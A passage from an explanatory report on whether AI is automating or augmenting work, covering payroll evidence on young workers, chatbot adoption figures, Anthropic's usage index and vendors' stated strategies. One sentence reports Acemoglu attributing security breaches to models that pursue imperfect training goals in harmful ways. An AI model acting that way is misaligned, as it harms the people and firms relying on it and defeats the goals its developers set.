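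The proposal has a serious difficulty, which Unger and Narayanan partly acknowledge. Companies are already collecting records of how people work in order to automate that work, and Unger and Narayanan mention that Meta is studying its own employees for this purpose. The same records could train an AI that works with employees or one that replaces them. Coding also shows that being able to read an agent's work doesn't keep people involved. Programmers can read everything a coding agent writes, yet more than half of the agent-written changes in Amplifying's sample had no human reviewer on GitHub. White-box agents would make collaboration possible, but employers would still have to want their workers involved.

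In October 2026 Acemoglu and Gans also debated how tightly to restrict AI. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), Acemoglu attributes the year's security breaches to "distorted intelligence", meaning models that pursue imperfect training goals in harmful ways. As Gans describes it, Acemoglu's remedy is to confine AI to safe domains, which would bring his position on safety close to the case for narrow tools. Gans, who discloses that he has an AI start-up, replies that such restrictions would have prevented most current uses of AI and left experiments to a privileged few. He would rather deal with problems as they arise. That approach works much better for a bad teaching tool, which a school can stop using, than for a failure from which nobody could recover.

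### Young workers in the payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) examined whether AI's effect on employment depends on whether it automates or augments work, using monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable. Employers mostly reduced the number of young workers rather than their pay, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of augmenting it.

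To separate automation from augmentation, the researchers used Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models for each occupation's tasks. Roughly, a conversation counts as automation if the user hands the task over to Claude, and as augmentation if the user works through it with Claude or learns from it.

This measure fits Acemoglu and colleagues' framework but can't settle their dispute with Tadepalli. It tracks how Claude's users behave, and many of them may not work in the occupation concerned. It also doesn't record which products employers bought. People may hand certain tasks to Claude because those tasks are easy to automate. If so, a firm that bought only assistants might also have needed fewer juniors.

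A tool that makes beginners more productive doesn't guarantee that companies will hire them. In customer service, an AI assistant helped novices most, yet SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, uses the field as one of two examples of occupations where young workers' employment fell while older workers' held up. The payroll data also include firms that replaced support workers with chatbots, however, so some of the decline may come from replacement rather than assistance.

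The gap has since widened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in an August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no widespread job losses, but young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. 冷眸 (2026), in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, reports that the comparable figure for July 2025 was 15%. The 16% cited earlier comes from a different calculation.

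The 19% is how far employment among exposed young workers fell behind employment in the less exposed group, not the share who lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed group had grown by 25%, employment in the exposed group would still have risen slightly (1.25 × 0.81 ≈ 1.01). 冷眸 adds that most of the change came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

The researchers call the result descriptive, according to 冷眸. The gap shrinks after they adjust for education, and part of the difference in trends began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. Once they adjust for each firm's overall hiring, the result depends more on the choice of statistical model.

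Iscenko and Millet (2026) dispute that AI explains the decline at all. Others have pointed to the sharp rise in interest rates. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that rates affect overall employment but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. This makes interest rates less likely to explain the whole gap, but it doesn't show how much of it AI caused.

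In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national household survey to check whether unemployment rose in June, July and August 2026. They found no significant increase among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The graduates' rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase that summer.

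Fairlie and Wu's result can be consistent with the payroll data. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed in the survey but is missing from the payroll data for programmers. The result makes mass unemployment among graduates unlikely so far, but it doesn't show that they are getting the jobs they trained for.

SIEPR reports that other researchers have found effects similar to those in ADP's records on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and the United Kingdom, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so any decline that began earlier that year probably had another cause, at least at first.

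A fall in entry-level hiring could do harm even if total employment stays the same. 冷眸 points out that searching for information, writing first drafts and filling in spreadsheets are also how beginners develop judgment. If companies give these tasks to AI and keep only their experienced staff, they may later lack people who know enough to work with the collaborative tools that Acemoglu and colleagues want. A single company has little reason to prevent this, because it can hope to hire people its competitors trained. Of the nine policies, the tax reform comes closest to addressing the problem, since it would cover the cost of training workers as well as employing them.

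## What people and firms have bought

Acemoglu and colleagues think the market rewards automation too much and collaborative tools too little. Sales figures can't settle this, because they don't show what people would have bought under different incentives. They can show how far general-purpose systems have spread, how many people pay for them and, in a few cases, how much of the work users hand over.

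### A billion users, mostly free

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published in late September, refers to a "collective" 1.2 billion weekly users. That suggests a total across the company's products, but IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) attributes the number to ChatGPT alone. OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users in February. CTV News reports that it passed a billion later than it had hoped because rivals were gaining ground.

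The largest of those rivals is Google's Gemini app. It had 950 million monthly users on July 22 and more than a billion by August 11, though Google did not say how many more (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users*). It gained 350 million users in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Monthly counts are higher than weekly ones because they include people who don't open the app every week. Many people also use both apps, so adding the two numbers together would count those people twice.

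Specialised products look tiny beside them.

| Product | Field | Size reported by the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's products | General | 1.2 billion weekly users (September 2026) |
| Gemini app | General | Over 1 billion monthly users (August 2026) |
| Duolingo | Language learning | About 50 million daily users (third quarter of 2025) |
| OpenEvidence | Medical questions | About 18 million consultations a month (December 2025) |
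| Dragon Copilot, from Microsoft | Clinical notes | Over 100,000 clinicians (January 2026) |
| Harvey | Law | About $190 million in annualized revenue (end of 2025) |

User counts understate the adoption of legal and medical products, because the United States has only about a million doctors and 1.3 million lawyers. The share of the profession using them is a better measure. OpenEvidence said in July 2025 that more than 40% of American doctors used it every day. If that is roughly right, a specialised product can dominate its field with fewer users than ChatGPT gains in a month.

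The table also leaves out most narrow AI in the strict sense, because people rarely think of it as AI or pay for it separately. Google Maps, Karnofsky's original example of a tool, passed 2 billion monthly users in 2024. Spam filters and card-fraud checks also reach very large numbers of people. General assistants have not displaced this kind of AI, and have mostly taken on jobs that no narrow product did well, such as drafting a letter or answering an odd question.

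User counts are a poor measure of how much people value a free product. When OpenAI had 900 million weekly users, it had just over 50 million subscribers, or about one for every 18 users. Businesses supplied more than 40% of its revenue, and it expected business revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of 2026. OpenAI was then taking in about $2 billion a month, so it would have matched Harvey's annual revenue in about three days.

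Only a small share of OpenAI's users use agents so far. IT之家 reports that Codex and ChatGPT Work together have more than 35 million weekly users, about 3% of OpenAI's 1.2 billion. Agents probably account for a much larger share of revenue, since they use far more computing per task and companies pay for most of it.

### The same sale counted twice

Sales of specialised products are also poor evidence against general models, because most of these products run on general models. Harvey started with OpenAI's models and added Anthropic's and Google's in May 2025. Duolingo has used GPT-4 to let learners practise conversation. If a law firm paid a company like Harvey $100 and that company passed $30 to OpenAI, the $100 would appear in a table of legal software as spending on specialised AI, and the $30 would appear in OpenAI's accounts as revenue from a general model.

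The model companies are also moving towards their customers' markets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) lists what OpenAI launched in September, including agents that a company can set up for accounting, marketing or legal work. Another product makes a model choose from a fixed list of options within a few tenths of a second, which is a very narrow use for a general-purpose AI company to sell. Buyers have therefore bought general models with different limits on them, rather than having to choose between general models and narrow products.

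### How much of the work people hand over

Anthropic publishes the most detailed evidence on how people use these products. Its Economic Index uses Claude to sort samples of anonymised conversations into five types. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little discussion. In a "feedback loop", the user asks for changes, for example to make an email more casual. The index counts both as automation and the other three types as augmentation: working through a task together, checking the user's own work, and learning about something.

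In January, Anthropic (2026) described how the split had changed on Claude.ai, its website for individual users. The August figures below are derived from the changes it reported between August and November. The February figure comes from PPC Land (2026).

| Sample from Claude.ai | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
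| February 2026 | 53% | not reported |

Automation briefly overtook augmentation and then fell back. Anthropic thinks new features such as memory and file creation may have encouraged people to collaborate more. It still sees a longer trend towards automation, because the share of directive conversations rose from 27% to 39% between January and August and then fell only to 32%. Four samples over 13 months, during which both the product and its users changed, are weak evidence for a trend in either direction.

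Businesses mostly reach Claude through a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. Part of this gap comes from the channel, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that firms prefer replacement to assistance. When a program sorts 10,000 invoices overnight, nobody is there to discuss them with Claude. An app that helps a nurse write notes may send Claude a single instruction, which would look like automation even though the nurse edits the result.

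Automation through the API then fell sharply in the February 2026 sample. Anthropic (2026) explains that Claude Code had grown to make up much of this traffic, and that it splits each coding job into many small requests, which the index labels separately. The fall may therefore reflect how the index counts requests more than a change in what firms do. The shares of two kinds of largely unsupervised work at least doubled in the same period: finding and emailing potential customers, and watching financial markets or proposing trades.

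A count of conversations also doesn't measure how much work each one contains. For example, if half the conversations in a sample were automated and each contained ten times as much work as each of the others, automation would account for 91% of the work.

A larger problem is that the index describes how one user works with Claude, while the argument about jobs concerns everyone affected. If a shop owner learns bookkeeping from Claude and then stops paying a bookkeeper, that use counts as augmentation. Yet it may count as automation when a translator has Claude draft a document, corrects the draft and takes on more clients.

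### The product matters as well as the model

The index also scores how much Claude decides for itself in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), which is closer to what this debate means by autonomy. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more on this score than the company's chatbot and its office agent, Cowork, taken together. About a third of the gap arose because people use Claude Code to make different things. The rest arose because people delegate more to Claude Code when making the same kinds of things. For example, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in the chatbot or Cowork, but a single instruction in Claude Code.

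Among conversations that used the same class of model, Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points, so it isn't fully explained by Claude Code users choosing the most capable models more often. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model, which fits the finding by Feng and colleagues that developers can set autonomy separately from capability. The comparison doesn't quite show that redesigning a product would change people's habits, since someone who already wants to hand over a job will open Claude Code to do it.

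Experienced users delegate less than new ones on Claude.ai but more in Claude Code. PPC Land reports that people who had signed up for Claude.ai at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely to give a directive and wait for the answer. They were more likely to build on Claude's drafts. In Claude Code, as the coding figures showed, experienced users let the agent act without approval about twice as often as new ones. This may be because programmers can run code to see whether it works, while someone drafting a difficult letter has to read it. Both experienced groups also exclude people who quit because Claude disappointed them, so learning alone doesn't explain either pattern.

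People seem to collaborate more with AI on well-paid work. In tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn as in tasks from the lowest-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that AI assists these workers more than it displaces them. But the tasks may simply be longer, and a firm might still need fewer people to do them.

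OpenAI sorts messages differently, into three categories defined in its *Signals individual data* (2026). "Asking" means seeking information, "doing" means wanting ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task, and "expressing" means sharing a feeling or view without wanting anything back. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that doing is more than twice as common at work as outside work, where asking is the largest category. These categories don't separate automation from augmentation either, because someone who asks for help tightening their own paragraph is "doing", even though the writing remains their task.

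By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages on consumer ChatGPT accounts were unrelated to paid work, and OpenAI (2026) found that the balance stayed in line with past trends in early 2026. These figures understate business use because they leave out companies' accounts and Codex, but they suggest that most of ChatGPT's billion users have bought, or use for free, something to consult. In Karnofsky's terms, they are using a tool, even though the model behind it is general.

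### What firms did after buying

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often required them to reorganise roles and workplaces around AI. The interviewees were Anthropic's customers describing their own decisions, and there was no comparison group. Still, the hiring result matches the American payroll data, in which most of the change for young workers came from hiring.

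Anthropic is one of the heaviest users of its own products. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, and the company hired a smaller share of junior technical staff. Hiring managers began to put more weight on judgement and less on technical knowledge. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

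That last figure shows the argument from Amdahl's law applying in a real company. Employees responded by building software to monitor their agents, which keeps people in charge, but less directly than if they read the work themselves. The six-to-one ratio is less meaningful than it looks because an hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's. Few other companies have staff who know the models so well, or have such good reasons to use them.

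### Why specialised language models lost ground

Narrow products have sold well in several fields, but language models trained for one field mostly have not. The usual example is BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023. It had 50 billion parameters and was trained on about half financial documents and half general writing. It did better on financial tests than open models of similar size.

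Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of GPT-4, which had no special training in finance. On questions that required calculations from company reports, BloombergGPT scored about 43% and GPT-4 about 76%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people and organisations in financial agreements, but a much simpler program trained only for that task scored far higher than both.

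The costs help to explain the result. Bloomberg trained the model on 512 chips for about 53 days, which would cost $2.6 million at the cloud price of roughly $4 per chip per hour, or about $8 for each of its approximately 325,000 terminal subscribers. Altman has said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, but ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by November 2023, so the cost per user was not much above $1. A general developer can therefore spend 40 times as much on a model and still charge each customer less for it. The calculation excludes the cost of running the models, but it shows why a single company, even a rich one, struggles to keep up.

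Much of the skill that specialists need is general. An analyst has to read carefully, do arithmetic and follow a long argument, and a model can learn all of this from text that has nothing to do with finance. In 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got GPT-4 to score 90.2% on a set of medical licensing exam questions by prompting it carefully. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained further on medical questions, had scored 86.5%. The legal AI company Harvey had built its product partly on a custom model, and in May 2025 it announced that seven general models outperformed its original system on its own legal test.

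Material that a general model doesn't have remains valuable. A legal product can find the relevant cases and give them to the model with the question, so the model need not have learned them in training. It can also check citations and keep each client's documents separate. When a better model comes out, the company swaps it in. This is why the market has favoured narrow products built on general models, the combination Relins and Birks trust least.

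Specialised models still perform best on data other than ordinary text, such as protein structures and mammograms. They also cost less when a firm repeats one small task millions of times. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They argued that agents should use small models for most routine steps. Falling prices for general models reduce the saving, but running a model on a company's own computers still has the advantage of keeping confidential data in-house.

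Regulation also favours narrow systems. The US Food and Drug Administration authorises a medical device for a stated use, which is easy to write for a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans and very hard for one that answers questions on any subject. By July 2025 its list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, about three-quarters of them in radiology. A company can offer doctors a general chatbot without this authorisation as long as it doesn't sell the chatbot as a medical device, so the same rule may leave general tools with less testing.

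### What workers say they want

If workers prefer assistance to replacement, assistive tools should be easier to introduce. The most careful study of their preferences is Stanford's *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), by Yijia Shao and colleagues. They asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their jobs. Before answering, each worker considered whether they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job if it were automated.

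Workers wanted AI to automate 46% of the tasks, mostly to free time for more valuable work. They also chose how much human involvement they wanted, on a five-level scale from none to continuous. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 45% of occupations. For nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

These answers fit neither camp very well, because workers want a lot of automation but also want to choose which tasks are automated. "Assist or replace" is therefore a poor question to ask about a whole product. An accountant might like software that files every receipt without supervision but resent software that advises clients.

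The Stanford team also compared what workers wanted automated with what start-ups offered and how people used Claude, and found mismatches in both. About 41% of the links the team drew between tasks and start-ups backed by Y Combinator, an investor in young technology companies, involved tasks that workers did not much want automated. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation, including tax preparers and data entry clerks, accounted for only 1.3% of Claude use in early data. Their employers may not have allowed it, or Claude may have been bad at their tasks at the time.

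Anthropic's spring 2026 survey linked the answers of about 9,700 users to their actual use of Claude. More than half described collaboration or work that still mattered when asked what they hoped an AI economy would look like in ten years. Just over half also hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of work. Anthropic found that the users who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and the most likely to think AI had made their skills more valuable. They reported learning as much as others.

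There is good reason to doubt the survey's answer about learning, since Bastani's pupils and METR's programmers both misjudged what AI had done for them. The sample is also unusual, as about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women. People whose employer replaced them with Claude would not have appeared in it. Even so, given these responses, it is hard to argue that people dislike delegation as such. Respondents worried more about other people's jobs than their own, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

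There is much less evidence that assistive design increases purchases. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel and Outlook, is a good test because it helps office workers with tasks they keep, and Microsoft already sells to their employers. By January 2026 it had 15 million paid seats, which is a large business but only about 3% of the more than 450 million commercial subscriptions to the underlying software. People who have an assistant also don't always use it. The maths tutors used theirs in only about three sessions out of ten.

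Unger and Narayanan write that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after automation disappointed them. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank partly fit that description, but a few cases can't establish a trend. To find out whether design matters, a seller would have to offer similar firms the same model at the same price, as an assistant to some and an agent to others, and compare renewals a year later. Software companies constantly run smaller experiments like this but seldom publish the results.

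People who pay for their own chatbot can pick whichever one suits them, but workers often use software that their employer bought. An employer buying for 5,000 people may care more about the wage bill than about what the workers prefer, in which case their preferences matter only if they can refuse to use the software or leave. Surveys of workers therefore predict the consumer market better than the business market, where OpenAI's revenue has been growing fastest.

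### Stated strategies and shipped products

AI companies increasingly describe their products as assistive, as Altman did in a May 2026 post that Tadepalli quotes. That same month, Altman said at a Commonwealth Bank of Australia event that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) presents both Altman and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as retreating from earlier forecasts.

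The agents OpenAI launched that September could assist workers or replace them. Called "dots", they are personal agents that stay on all the time, and OpenAI described them as taking on "ongoing responsibilities". The versions for accounting, marketing and legal work are named after departments where people now work. But 凤凰网 describes a shared workspace for people and dots, and a new kind of document that both can edit. An accountant could use such an agent as a capable junior, or a company could use it instead of hiring one. Nothing in the launch conflicts with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

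Microsoft has gone further in its public statements. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that serves people, stays within limits, is not highly autonomous and tends to focus on particular fields such as medicine. This is close to what Aguirre recommends. Three months later Suleyman predicted that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of accountants and lawyers within 12 to 18 months. Mousicos reports that by June he was saying AI would help these workers complete tasks rather than replace their roles.

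The two forecasts can't easily both be right, because AI has nothing left to assist with in a job whose tasks are all automated. Microsoft's products don't settle which is right, since Copilot began as an assistant and now includes agents. Microsoft also sells Agent 365, which keeps track of a company's agents, including OpenAI's specialist dots. A company would have little need for Agent 365 if it expected AI only to help people one at a time.

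Some newer companies focus on collaboration. Researchers from Anthropic, xAI and Google founded humans& to build AI that helps people work together. In January 2026, before releasing a product, it raised $480 million at a valuation of about $4.5 billion. Its investors made a serious bet that Acemoglu and colleagues are right about an unserved market, but no customer had yet chosen its product over an ordinary agent.

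Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, said at its launch that it wanted to build systems that work with people, instead of concentrating only on fully autonomous ones. Its first product, Tinker, came out that October and lets developers retrain open models without managing the computers. Tinker makes specialised models cheaper to build, which might help to reverse some of their losses since BloombergGPT. But customers decide whether the models they train will assist workers or replace them, and can use Tinker to build either a tutor's helper or a substitute for a call centre.
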